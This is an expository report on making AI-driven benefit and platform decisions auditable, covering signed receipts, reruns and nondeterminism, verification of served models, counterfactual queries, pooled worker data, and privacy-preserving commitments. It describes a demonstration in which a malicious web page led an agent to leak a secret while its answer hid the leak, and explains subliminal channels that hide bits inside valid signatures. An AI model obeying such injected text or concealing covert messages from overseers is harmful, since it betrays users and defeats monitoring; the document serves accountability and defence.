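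Requiring signatures from both sides also protects against a stolen key. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) studies organisations whose AI agents pass tasks to each other. Suppose the agency's agent hands identity checks to a contractor's agent, and a thief steals the contractor's key. If only the contractor signs, the thief can create a valid record of a check the agency never ordered. If the agency must also sign the handover, the false record fails verification. In a live test, all 30 genuine tasks passed and the forged one failed. The average time per task rose from 771 to 813 milliseconds, or about 5.5%. The second signature does not help if the thief has both keys or the two organisations collude.

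*Notarized Agents* compares Sello with seven rivals and says that the receiving service doesn't sign in any of them. But it also describes one of the seven, Signet, as letting the called server hold its own key and sign its responses, so by that description Signet should count as having the feature.

| Design | Who signs | Who could falsify a new record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logging products for AI agents | Usually nobody | The operator | In wide use |
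| Pipelock and Attested Intelligence | The operator's gateway | The operator | Available products |
| Beshane's receipts | The operator, with the client keeping a copy | The operator, but it can't disown the receipt later | Research prototype |
| Sello | The service that the agent calls | That service | Working code, no adopters |
| Liu and Yu's handover records | Both organisations | Neither organisation alone | Research prototype |
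| Certificate Transparency | The authority and at least two logs | The authority, but it can't hide the certificate without the logs' help | In all major browsers |

### When a receipt never comes

Every design so far depends on someone issuing the receipt. An agency that wants to leave no evidence can withhold it, and the claimant may not know she should have received one. Numbering, deadlines and a rule invalidating decisions without receipts each help with part of this problem.

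If the agency numbers its receipts and claimants pool them, a jump from 5,209 to 5,211 shows that another receipt may exist. If two claimants both hold a receipt numbered 5,210, they have proof that the agency is keeping two logs. As with a numbered log, though, a decision the agency never numbered leaves no gap.

Numbering slows the system down because each decision has to wait for the next number. When Beshane's system saved every record to disk before answering, it handled about 240 requests a second, however many ran at once. Going from one worker to eight only lengthened the typical wait, from 4 to 32 milliseconds. The system is still far faster than a benefits agency needs. Numbering also exposes how many decisions the agency makes. Anyone who receives number 5,210 on Monday and 5,900 on Friday can work out that the agency issued 690 decisions in between.

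If the agency has to return a receipt within a minute, a claimant without one knows at once that something is wrong and can apply again through an adviser or by recorded post. But she needs an outside record of her attempt to show that she sent the claim. Deadlines also produce false alarms whenever a network fails.

*Notarized Agents* sketches a stronger version, in which certain services send a signed "heartbeat" at fixed intervals whether or not the agent has called them. A missing heartbeat suggests that someone is suppressing receipts, although a host that controls the network could block the heartbeats too. Similarly, the agency could send every claimant a signed monthly statement that lists its decisions about her or says there were none. At Sello's speed, creating the 120,000 statements needed each year for 10,000 claimants would take under a minute of computing time, though people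 would also have to read them.

The strictest rule is that a decision without a receipt has no effect, and software can enforce a version of it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, which prevents an AI service from sending a user's data anywhere until a protected log has recorded what it is sending, to whom and why. In one demonstration, a malicious web page tricked an agent that was looking up a café's opening hours into leaking a secret. The agent's answer mentioned only the hours, but the log recorded the leak. Creating the log entry before sending added 0.44% to the time that a set of test tasks took.

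Shiina and colleagues considered sending each record straight to the user and waiting for a reply, but agents have to keep working while their users are offline. They therefore leave the log with the service provider and rely on special hardware to protect it from tampering. The hardware alone isn't enough, because a provider could run two genuine logs, write to one and show the user the other. CORDE prevents this by having the user check that the AI service writes to the same log she reads.

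With Chrome's new certificates, the rule would apply to the whole web. At present, an authority signs a certificate and then logs it. Under the new design, the authority logs the entry first, and the certificate is a proof that the entry is in the log. According to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), nobody will be able to issue a certificate without putting it in a public log. In early 2027, Google plans to invite organisations that already run Certificate Transparency logs to help launch the first public certificates of this kind.

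A law could make a refusal of benefits void unless the agency had offered the claimant a valid receipt. A missing receipt would then hurt the agency instead of the claimant. The rule should depend on the agency's offer, not her acknowledgement, or she could cancel any refusal by not replying. It should also cover only decisions that go against her, so a lost receipt doesn't cancel an approval.

The rule works best when the agency wants to stop a payment that someone already gets, because the payment continues until the agency issues a proper receipt. It does little for a new applicant, because a void refusal leaves her claim undecided and she still has no money. To help her, the law would have to order a provisional payment once the deadline passed, which could be expensive. If an outage left 300 correct refusals without receipts, and each household received 400 pounds before the agency could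 reissue the refusals, the agency would pay out 120,000 pounds and might not recover all of it.

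## Testing a decision from the copies: rerunning, varying inputs and pooling

A claimant with a full set of signed receipts can prove what she reported and what the agency answered, but not that the answer was wrong or how the system reached it. This hardly matters when the rule is public and simple. If her copy shows "income 1,240, refused" and the legal limit is 1,300, anyone can see the mistake. But if the agency's model combines forty facts about her into a risk score of 0.71 and refuses everyone above 0.70, even a fully authentic copy doesn't tell her what her score should have been.

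To learn more, someone has to test the system, starting from the copy. They can run the system again on the same input or a slightly different one, or compare her copy with those of other claimants.

### Running the same decision again

A rerun tests whether the system described in the record gives the recorded answer. If the record shows that model 4.2 refused the claim, but model 4.2 approves it when given the same input, the record is probably wrong or incomplete.

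The test is fair only if everything that affects the answer is the same as it was on 3 March. That includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the agency's instructions and settings, the income limit, and the random seed (a number that determines the system's random choices). It also includes the pay report as it read that morning, because the employer may have corrected it since. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that if the record leaves these out, an auditor who gets a different answer can't tell whether chance, a new model version or a changed input caused it.

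*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) distinguishes running an old claim through today's system from reconstructing the decision under the rules that applied at the time. A faithful reconstruction using the mistaken limit of 1,200 would refuse the claimant again. That would confirm the record, but somebody would still have to notice that the limit was wrong.

Reconstruction also depends on intermediate records. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test on 44 records from a system in which AI agents develop trading strategies. The researchers could replay all 44 decisions when the files were organised by stage and linked together, but none when the same files were unorganised or when they had only the final outputs. The successful replays reused a judgement that the model had already made, so they avoided the hardest step, getting a language model to produce the same judgement again.

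### Why identical input can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every possible next token. Operators often let the model choose at random among the high-scoring ones. They can make those choices repeatable by fixing the random seed, or turn the randomness off so that the model always takes the top-scoring token.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with random sampling turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, run this way, received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

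The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The chips that run language models round in a similar way, and the order in which they add depends on how many requests the server is handling together, so the claimant's answer could depend on how many other people were using the system at 10:04.

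Rounding matters only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next one, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but each token affects the ones after it, so the texts differ more as they go on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and type of chips can change answers too, and that the problem is worst in reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. A system that writes two pages of reasoning before "approve" or "refuse" has many chances to diverge between runs.

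An auditor cares more about changes in the decision than changes in the wording, and can measure how often the decision changes by rerunning the claim many times with different seeds. If the system refuses the claim in 98 of 100 reruns, chance had little to do with the result. If it refuses 55 times, the result was close to a coin toss, which a single run would not have revealed, and the claimant could reasonably appeal on that ground alone.

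An agency could rerun a claim until the system refuses it. A rule could prevent this by requiring the agency to take the random seed from the hash of the claimant's signed claim. This would work only if the system always gave the same answer for the same claim and seed.

### What identical answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab made the answers identical by forcing the chip to add numbers in the same order, however many requests it was handling. All 1,000 answers then matched. On a smaller model, this change increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42, so the server produced about 38% fewer answers per second. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives the loss of throughput as 61.5%, which is actually the increase in time.

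One request that needs a repeatable answer can slow down every other request running with it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 requests together at 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 had to be repeatable, the older method slowed the whole group to about 415 tokens a second. Their system generates text at normal speed, rechecks it in blocks of a fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. For more than half of requests, it never had to go back. The system rechecks only the requests that need repeatable answers, so an agency could use it for decisions on claims and leave it off for its chatbot.

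*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead pads each group of requests to a constant size, so the chip always adds numbers in the same order. In one test with 32 requests, each step of generation took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 88.4 with the older method and 32.6 with CoRun.

CoRun guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software, with the same weights and settings. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the whole server has to be repeatable, because repeatable arithmetic doesn't help if the scheduling software feeds it different input. An agency that replaces its servers in June may therefore be unable to reproduce a March decision exactly, even if it has kept the model.

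### Checking an answer that doesn't match exactly

An auditor can also allow for small rounding differences and check for larger ones. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) feed the operator's answer through a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and measure how far each token scores below the one the copy would have chosen. Honest operators match the copy on over 98% of tokens, and most of the mismatches are near-ties. The check is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process a finished text all at once.

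The researchers tested it on three models, with false alarms held to 1%.

| What the operator did wrong | Text needed to detect it reliably |
|---|---|
| Ran a heavily compressed model to save money | About 300 tokens |
| Used the wrong seed | 100 to 500 tokens |
| Compressed the model's working memory | Typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
| Set the randomness slightly too high | A few thousand tokens on matching hardware; on mixed hardware, the standard score failed for one model |

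Karvonen and colleagues say that this method verifies a batch of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens as a whole. A refusal letter might contain only 200 tokens, so the method could miss a fault in a single claim. It could show that the agency ran the right model in March, but if the agency had tampered with two claims out of thousands, averaging could hide the evidence.

A second version of the check needs far less text. The operator saves a compressed snapshot of the model's internal state with each answer, and the auditor compares it with a snapshot from the trusted copy. Two tokens were enough to detect that a model had been heavily compressed. But a matching snapshot shows only that the model processed the text. An agency could write its own refusal, run the model over it and save the resulting snapshot, so an auditor would want the seed-based check as well.

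Both checks need the model's weights. If the agency rents a closed model, only the company that owns it, or an inspector it lets in, can run the checks. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that outsiders can run. It compares a service's answers to set questions with a stored fingerprint of the model the service advertises. The test shows what the service is running today, which may not be what it ran in March.

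In principle, a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model, but the computing time is still a problem. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a fairly small model.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a way to reduce the work by proving only a random sample of the steps, after the operator has committed to all of them. For a model with 70 billion weights, the plan has 163 pieces, of which the auditor always checks two and samples from the other 161. If 20 of those 161 are false and the auditor samples 20, the chance of catching at least one is about 94%. If only one is false, the chance is 12%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch an operator that swapped the whole model but likely to miss one that altered a single step.

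### When the model has been retired

Companies regularly withdraw old models, so the one that made a decision may be unavailable if a claimant appeals more than a year later. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software for recording what AI agents do, but does not guarantee that answers from models on other companies' servers can be reproduced. Those models change over time, so asking one the same question a month later isn't a true rerun.

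NovaFabric can still rerun the rest of the software using the model's recorded answers. Suppose a language model read the claimant's payslip as 1,240 and ordinary code then compared that figure with the limit. An auditor could supply the recorded 1,240 and check whether the code applied the right limit. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the model would read the payslip the same way again.

If the agency used a model whose weights anyone can download, a claimants' union could keep its own copy, and a hash of the weights in the decision record would confirm that the union had the same version. For other models, the operator has to keep the old version. Stewart proposes that if the operator fails to keep it, a reviewer should presume in favour of the person challenging the decision.

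### Changing one fact at a time

Stewart found in a survey of court cases that almost nobody won without evidence about the algorithm, and wants people to be able to generate such evidence themselves. Under "counterfactual interrogation rights", someone who receives an adverse decision could submit altered versions of their application to a test copy of the system and see what changes. Many lenders already offer explanations such as "we would have approved you with 5,000 more in income", but the lender chooses which fact to vary, whereas these rights would let the applicant choose.

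In an invented example, a lender approves anyone who scores 0.60 or more, and an applicant scored 0.55. She is proud of her steady job, which pays 15 pounds an hour for 40 hours a week, and doesn't understand why she fell short.

 She submits four versions of the application.

| What she submits | Score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The original application, unchanged | 0.55 | The test copy matches the system that refused her |
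| Her surname in another common spelling | 0.56 | The spelling hardly matters |
| The same pay, written as 31,200 pounds a year | 0.63 | The format of her income decided the outcome |
| A higher income of 36,000 pounds a year | 0.64 | Income matters, as it should |

The third result would give her grounds for appeal, because her income is the same however she writes it. But it wouldn't prove the lender wrong, since the lender might reply that hourly workers lose their jobs more often, so the format carries information. Stewart expects this kind of dispute and would make the lender justify the difference to an independent reviewer.

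An operator could build a test system that behaves better than the real one, as carmakers did with emissions tests. If she holds a signed copy of her application and the score, she can check that the test system at least gives the same score for the unchanged application in the first row. A determined cheat could program the test system to pass that check too, so Stewart would also have regulators run unannounced tests with unusual changes.

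The same right would help the benefit claimant find the mistaken limit. She knows that the system refused an income of 1,240, so she tries 620, then keeps trying the figure halfway between the highest approved income and the lowest refused one. This takes at most 11 queries to find the limit to the nearest pound, and she learns that the system used 1,200 instead of the 1,300 set by law. It works only on the March version, since the corrected system would apply the right limit.

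### How many questions to allow

Stewart suggests 50 queries for each decision. A standard set of 10 to 15 would cover characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, and the applicant could use the rest to test her own suspicions. She would see scores and rankings but nothing from inside the model.

The 50-query limit is meant to stop people from copying the model or learning to cheat it. Stewart estimates that 50 queries would cover less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical system. But the benefit claimant needed only 11 queries to find a threshold exactly, so 50 would reveal about four thresholds. This does no harm when the thresholds are published in law, but a fraudster could exploit knowing that the agency never checks claims below a certain amount. For fraud detection, Stewart would allow testing only through licensed representatives.

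People could also combine their queries. A hundred applicants with 50 queries each would have 5,000, so Stewart wants operators to flag groups who submit identical changes. But a union testing for discrimination would also submit identical changes, and elsewhere Stewart encourages people to share the patterns they find. Operators would need a way to distinguish the union from the groups Stewart is worried about, such as registering it in advance. Stewart also mentions a cap of 10 queries a month across all of a person's applications. Taken literally, this would spread the 50 queries over five months.

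Random variation can produce false alarms. If each of 50 harmless changes has a 1% chance of tipping the result this way, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. An applicant should therefore submit the original several times first, to see how much the score varies without any changes. For changes that don't tip the result, Stewart would normally require the applicant's ranking to shift by more than 15 percentile points before a review. Stewart estimates that a 10-point threshold would trigger a review for about 40% of changes, and a 20-point threshold for about 8%. Stewart admits that the figures for random variation come from informal testing.

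No operator has yet been required to offer such a system. The nearest precedent is housing discrimination testing in the United States, where since 1968 testers have sent landlords paired applications that differ only in a trait such as race. Trained staff at civil rights groups usually do this work rather than the people looking for a home, and many applicants testing an AI decision would probably need similar help to choose what to vary.

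### Patterns that need many copies

A person can't detect some faults from her own case alone, however often she reruns it. If an app changes its pay formula and a worker earns less that month, she can't tell whether the formula, a quiet month or her own choices caused the drop.

Dana Calacci and Alex Pentland built the Shipt Calculator with groups representing workers at Shipt, an American delivery platform. After the company changed its pay algorithm, workers used the tool to combine their pay receipts and compare their earnings before and after. The new algorithm had affected them unevenly, so the workers who complained and those who saw no problem could both have been right. The receipts were copies the workers already had, and pooling them didn't require the company's permission.

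The Shipt project partly inspired a much larger study, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

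After adjusting for inflation, average pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 for each hour a driver was logged in and available, comparing the year before the change with the year after. Uber doesn't count time spent waiting for a job, and on its definition pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Among 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. (Binns and colleagues say that pay fell further in this group than overall, but their figures for it, £18.52 and £17.07, show a smaller drop.)

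In response to earlier press reports of cuts as high as 47%, an Uber spokesman said this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for years. The study partly supports him, because Uber's average cut stayed at 25%. But the median cut rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half.

Uber also took a larger share of expensive fares, so averaging its percentage cut across trips understates its share of the total. Suppose it keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare. The average cut is 25%, but Uber keeps £15.50 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 31%. The researchers estimated that the amount Uber kept after paying the driver, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving.

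The study's conclusion that dynamic pricing made drivers' experience much less valuable looks weaker. Binns and colleagues infer this because statistical models trained on 2022 trips were useless for predicting pay in 2023. But in their own results, a model trained on 2019 trips predicted 2024 pay well, scoring 0.83 where 1 is perfect. Something other than the pricing change may have contributed to the failure in 2023.

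### Who joins the pool

The 258 drivers, out of roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, had all signed up with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers. Drivers with a grievance may be more likely to sign up. Comparing the same 114 people before and after the change removes some of this bias, since a driver who always earned little can't make pay appear to fall, but it doesn't show that other drivers had the same experience. The study also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of other changes at the time, such as an influx of new drivers competing for work.

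Selection could badly distort a pool of benefit decisions. Suppose the agency refuses 20% of claims, and people it refuses are four times as likely as people it approves to send the union their copy. Half of the copies in the pool will then be refusals. A union that assumed the pool was representative would accuse the agency of refusing claims at two and a half times the true rate.

Signed receipts could reduce this problem if claimants' phones sent them to the union automatically on the day they applied, before anyone knew the result. Union members might still differ from other claimants, but refused claimants would no longer be overrepresented.

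Pooling also works well with varied inputs. If the pool shows that the system refuses part-time workers more often, the cause might be their hours or something else that part-time workers have in common. A claimant can find out whether her hours affect the decision in her case by changing only them in the test system.

### Copies that the company makes on request

The Uber drivers got their data through the right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to request their data, and Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver. Getting platforms to respond often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

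These files came from Uber's internal systems and contained information the drivers had never seen. Uber had removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements after introducing dynamic pricing, and it banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. The files included the fares but no number identifying each trip, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by time.

But the researchers used only files that Uber released between October 2023 and December 2024. For a trip in early 2016, they had the record as it stood in Uber's systems more than seven years later. If somebody had altered that record in 2018, the released file would have contained the altered version.

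Fields can also change meaning without any tampering. Until February 2022, a column called "original fare" held what the passenger had paid. After that, it apparently held something else, and the separate entries for Uber's commission disappeared, around the time Uber changed its payment arrangements to comply with a court ruling. A year later, the column seemed to show passengers' fares again. The researchers discovered this by checking with drivers and passengers, and had to leave a year out of their analysis of Uber's cut. Without those checks, they might have mistaken the column's new meaning for a change in Uber's cut.

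Uber can't alter a receipt that a driver saved in 2016, as it could a file it releases later, but the receipt contains only what Uber chose to show him that week. The two kinds of copy are most useful together. If a released file agrees with every receipt that drivers happened to save, an auditor has some reason to trust the rest of the file, provided Uber didn't know which receipts the drivers had.

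*FairFare* (2025) presents a similar tool, which collects American drivers' data to estimate Uber's cut. According to Binns and colleagues, it influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers a ride's fare, distance and direction before they accept it.

For the benefits agency's system, the methods can answer different questions.

| Question | One copy | Rerun | Varied input | Pool of copies |
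|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did she report, and what did the agency answer? | Yes, if both sides signed | No | No | Only for people whose copies are in it |
| Did the recorded version produce this answer? | No | Yes, if the agency kept everything needed | No | No |
| Did the result depend on chance? | No | Yes, after many reruns | Only with repeated queries | Perhaps, if identical claims got different answers |
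| Which fact tipped the decision? | Only if the rule is public | No | Yes, for her claim | It can suggest which facts to test |
| Does the system treat one group worse? | No | No | Only as far as her own claim shows | Yes, if the contributors are typical |
| Is the rule itself lawful? | No | No | No | No |

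## Privacy and secrecy: holding a fingerprint instead of the contents

A claimants' union that pools 10,000 decision records can find patterns that no claimant could see alone, but it would also hold details of 10,000 households' incomes, rents and health problems. Each additional holder increases the risk of a leak. The records also contain information the agency has reason to protect, such as the score above which it checks for fraud, and anyone with enough inputs and scores could work out roughly how its model behaves. OpenAI raised similar privacy concerns when a court ordered it to hand over 20 million chats.

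### More leaks, fewer losses

Suppose each holder has a 2% chance per year of leaking a record and a 2% chance of losing it, independently of the others. With three holders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, and the chance that all three lose the record is 0.02³, or 0.0008%.

| Full copies | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance of losing every copy in a year |
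|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 5.88% | 0.0008% |

The second copy removes nearly all the risk of losing every copy. The third adds almost as much risk of a leak as the second did, and is mainly useful for determining which of the other two has changed.

The size of a leak also matters. If only the agency has the 10,000 records, a 2% chance each year of losing control of its database means an average of 200 leaked records a year. If claimants also keep their own records on their phones, and 2% of the phones leak each year, that adds another 200 on average, but each leak exposes only one household's details. If the union instead keeps a copy of all 10,000 records, with the same 2% risk, that also adds 200 on average, but all 10,000 could leak at once.

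These figures assume that the holders fail independently. If all three rent storage from the same cloud company, and there is a 0.1% chance that it destroys everything, the chance of total loss is also about 0.1%, more than 100 times the figure in the table.

The risk of a leak also grows with time. If three holders each keep a record for five years, the chance of a leak is about 26%. If they delete it after 13 months, normally the limit for even a late challenge to a Universal Credit decision, the chance is about 6.4%.

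### Keeping less, for less time

European privacy law also favours holding less data. Article 5 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) limits personal data to what an organisation needs for its purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It also limits how long the organisation may keep data that identifies people. Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to identify the minimum they need and hold "that much information, but no more". The Irish Data Protection Commission says in *Principles of Data Protection* that organisations must keep the storage period to "a strict minimum".

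These rules don't prohibit second copies, because what is necessary depends on the purpose. A union that keeps records so its members can appeal needs the reported income, the decision and the system version, but not anyone's bank details. It mostly doesn't need those records after the deadline for appeals. Keeping everything in case a pattern turns up would be harder to justify. The claimant has more freedom, since the regulation doesn't apply to what people keep for purely personal use.

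Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that stronger audit evidence means more records, kept for longer. They recommend tamper-evident records only for what an audit's conclusions depend on, not for everything an AI agent does. But someone has to choose those records in advance, and few people would have picked the test times that exposed the fault in the Bern intensive care unit.

Deleting too much can prevent an audit. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a British police force's face recognition system. Deleting the images of people it didn't recognise protected their privacy but made it harder to check whether the system treated different groups fairly.

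### What recording does to staff

Records of an AI decision also describe the people who work with the system. Chappidi and colleagues argue that keeping records for accountability changes the work being recorded. They build on a 1993 paper by Philip Agre about how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. In one of their examples, employers log when staff badge into the office. Some staff badge in briefly and leave, so employers start measuring how long they stay. Amazon, for instance, began requiring visits of at least two hours.

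Their survey, which Brandes also cites, covered 100 people in 21 countries who worked with algorithmic systems. In 47% of cases, the organisation used its records to monitor or improve staff performance. About a fifth said employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, often for the better, and 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described an "Orwellian feeling". Only 18% agreed that reuse of the data for other purposes was a concern.

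One respondent had seen colleagues make mass changes to data to meet their targets, then reverse them once the audit was over. This is an argument for counterpart copies, because a copy already held outside the organisation would expose the changes.

But outside copies could make staff more defensive. If every claimant received a record of each change a caseworker made, with the caseworker's name, some caseworkers might stop making sensible exceptions, or settle them by phone, where they wouldn't be logged. The agency could replace the name with a staff code and identify the caseworker only if a tribunal asked.

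The survey can't show how likely this is. Chappidi and colleagues recruited participants through an online platform. Most participants had no more than five years' experience, and all were describing their own workplaces. Most of the records were for internal use, so the answers provide little evidence of how staff behave when an opponent gets a copy.

### A hash with random data added

The union can help settle a dispute without reading anybody's record. Suppose the agency and the claimant each keep the full record, and the union keeps only a hash of it. If the agency's copy later shows an income of 1,420 and the claimant's shows 1,240, a tribunal can hash both copies and see which one matches the union's hash. The hash serves the same purpose as the foot of a medieval fine, but someone who breaks into the union's computers won't find anyone's income there.

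Replacing one of three full copies with a hash lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 5.88% to 3.96%. It raises the chance of losing the contents altogether from 0.0008% to 0.04%, because nobody can turn a hash back into the record.

A bare hash doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. If the union had the hash of "1240", a thief could hash every whole number from 0 to 5,000 and look for a match, which would take a laptop less than a second. Hashing the claimant's name along with her income wouldn't help if the thief knew her name.

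The solution is to add a long random string, called a salt, before hashing:

c = H(r ‖ record)

Here r is the salt, H is the hash function, and c is the commitment that the union keeps. With 128 random bits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts, far too many to try. The claimant and the agency keep the salt with the record, and the union never sees it.

A salted hash is still personal data under European law, so the union would still need a lawful reason to keep its hashes. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Blockchains are shared logs designed so that nobody can erase an entry. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports that the board considers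 unsalted hashes generally insufficient to keep data confidential on a public blockchain. The board advises putting only salted or keyed hashes there and storing the original and the salt elsewhere.

Commitments can also protect the agency's secrets. On 3 March it could give the claimant a salted hash of its fraud threshold, then reveal the threshold to a tribunal if she appealed. It couldn't substitute a different threshold in August. But if the agency had destroyed the salt or the settings file, her hash would prove only that the agency had given her a commitment, not what the threshold was.

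Commitments therefore need a rule for cases where someone can't open them. The tribunal could count a failure to produce matching contents against the agency, whether or not anyone had destroyed them deliberately. That is stricter than the American rule on lost records, which reserves its harshest penalties for intentional destruction. The stricter rule is easier to defend here because the agency would have known from the day of the decision which file it had to keep.

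### Sealed deposits and split keys

A neutral archive could instead hold an encrypted copy of the full record while someone else holds the key. The agency can't destroy the archive's copy, and the archive can't read it. (The receipts in the Sello protocol work similarly, except that the owner holds the key.) When the retention period ends, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, until somebody breaks the encryption, as PPC Land notes.

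But the archive can't tell whether the file it receives contains the March decision or gibberish, so somebody has to open a few deposits at random to check.

If the agency holds the only key, it can prevent anyone from opening the file. If a court holds it, a careless or corrupt court official could read everything. Splitting the key avoids relying on one holder.

Suppose the key is 7315. The agency picks a random number, 2648, and gives it to the union. The agency keeps 4667 and erases the original key. The two numbers add up to 7315, but neither alone reveals anything about the key. Opening the file then requires both sides to agree, which gives the agency a veto.

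A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 removes the veto by letting any two of three holders recover the key. The number 7, for example, can be hidden as the starting height of a straight line that rises by a random amount, say 3, with each step. The agency gets the height after one step (10), the union the height after two (13) and the archive the height after three (16). Together, the union and the archive can work out that the line rises by 3 per step and trace it back to 7. One point isn't enough, because lines from every possible starting height pass through it. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers.

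The table applies the same 2% yearly risks to the pieces of the key. It assumes that a thief already has the encrypted file and that the file itself never gets lost.

| Arrangement | Chance that the contents leak | Chance that nobody can read them |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 2% | 2% |
| Three full copies | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Split key, all three pieces needed | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| Split key, any two of three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

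On these figures, requiring any two of three pieces is safer in both respects than keeping one full copy. In practice, the agency and the union will often disagree about whether to open a file, and the archive, as the neutral party, will then decide whether the union can read a record the agency wants to keep secret.

China has designed a national system that splits information between two government bodies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system would identify the owner of an AI agent. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agent is theirs. The State Information Center can link the agent to a pseudonym but not to a name, so neither body can identify the owner alone.

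He and his colleagues, several of whom work for organisations behind the system, wrote before its planned launch and report no results from its use. They concede that a state can compel both bodies to cooperate. But they argue that this would at least leave a procedural trail in two places, and that a mathematically split key has the same weakness if one government has power over all the holders. Still, two agencies of one state aren't opponents, and a claimants' union would have more reason to fight an order to hand over its piece.

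### Showing one field at a time

Often only part of a record is in dispute. With selective disclosure, the claimant can prove what income she reported without revealing her medical history. The agency hashes each field with a separate salt, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and signs the root. She shows the tribunal her income, its salt and the few hashes needed to recompute the root. Without separate salts, anyone could find the answer to "disabled, yes or no?" in two guesses.

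He and colleagues cite the European Union's digital identity wallet as an example of this approach, because users choose what to reveal each time they use it.

Selective disclosure is weak as audit evidence because the party disclosing a record chooses which fields to show. The agency could show the correct income limit and leave out the field recording a caseworker's edit. If the format has a fixed list of fields, the tribunal can see that one is missing and order the agency to reveal it. Selective disclosure can also weaken the claimant's privacy. If she shows her income to a landlord and her health details to a charity, both will see the same signed root and could use it to combine what they know about her.

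### Instruments on the other side's territory

Governments faced a similar conflict between secrecy and proof when they negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. To verify a ban on nuclear tests, a monitoring country would place instruments in a host country to detect explosions. The host would want to read every message the instruments sent, in case the monitor was also using them to spy, while the monitor would want to know that the host hadn't altered the readings.

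Encrypting the messages with one shared key doesn't satisfy both sides. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains that a host who has the key in advance can read the messages but can also forge them. If the host gets the key afterwards, it must let each message leave unread. Digital signatures solve this with a secret key and a matching public key. The host can use the public key to read each message before passing it on, but can't forge one.

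A third country still wouldn't know whom to believe. If the monitor had the secret key, it could invent an explosion, and a guilty host could claim that the monitor had done so. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, solves this by linking two or more such channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. For example, the instrument might sign every reading with one key from the monitor and another from the host. None of the data has to be secret, and an outside arbiter can rely on it because forging a reading without detection would take all the participants acting together.

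Simmons assumes that the instruments work and considers only tampering with their data. If the host muffled a sensor, every signature on the false reading would still be valid.

*Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, a study of the network that monitors the nuclear test ban, similarly recommends that several parties share responsibility for managing the keys.

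### Secrets hidden in a signature

Spying is possible even when every message is read. In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that the scheme's messages needed signatures that the Soviets could verify and the Americans couldn't forge, but those signatures could carry hidden information.

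Suppose every message can be signed in two valid ways, and the Soviet equipment uses the first to mean 0 and the second to mean 1. The Americans would check each signature and find nothing wrong. But ten messages could identify one silo, because ten choices between two signatures give 1,024 combinations. By 1998, according to Simmons, a single signature of the most popular kinds could hide a couple of hundred bits.

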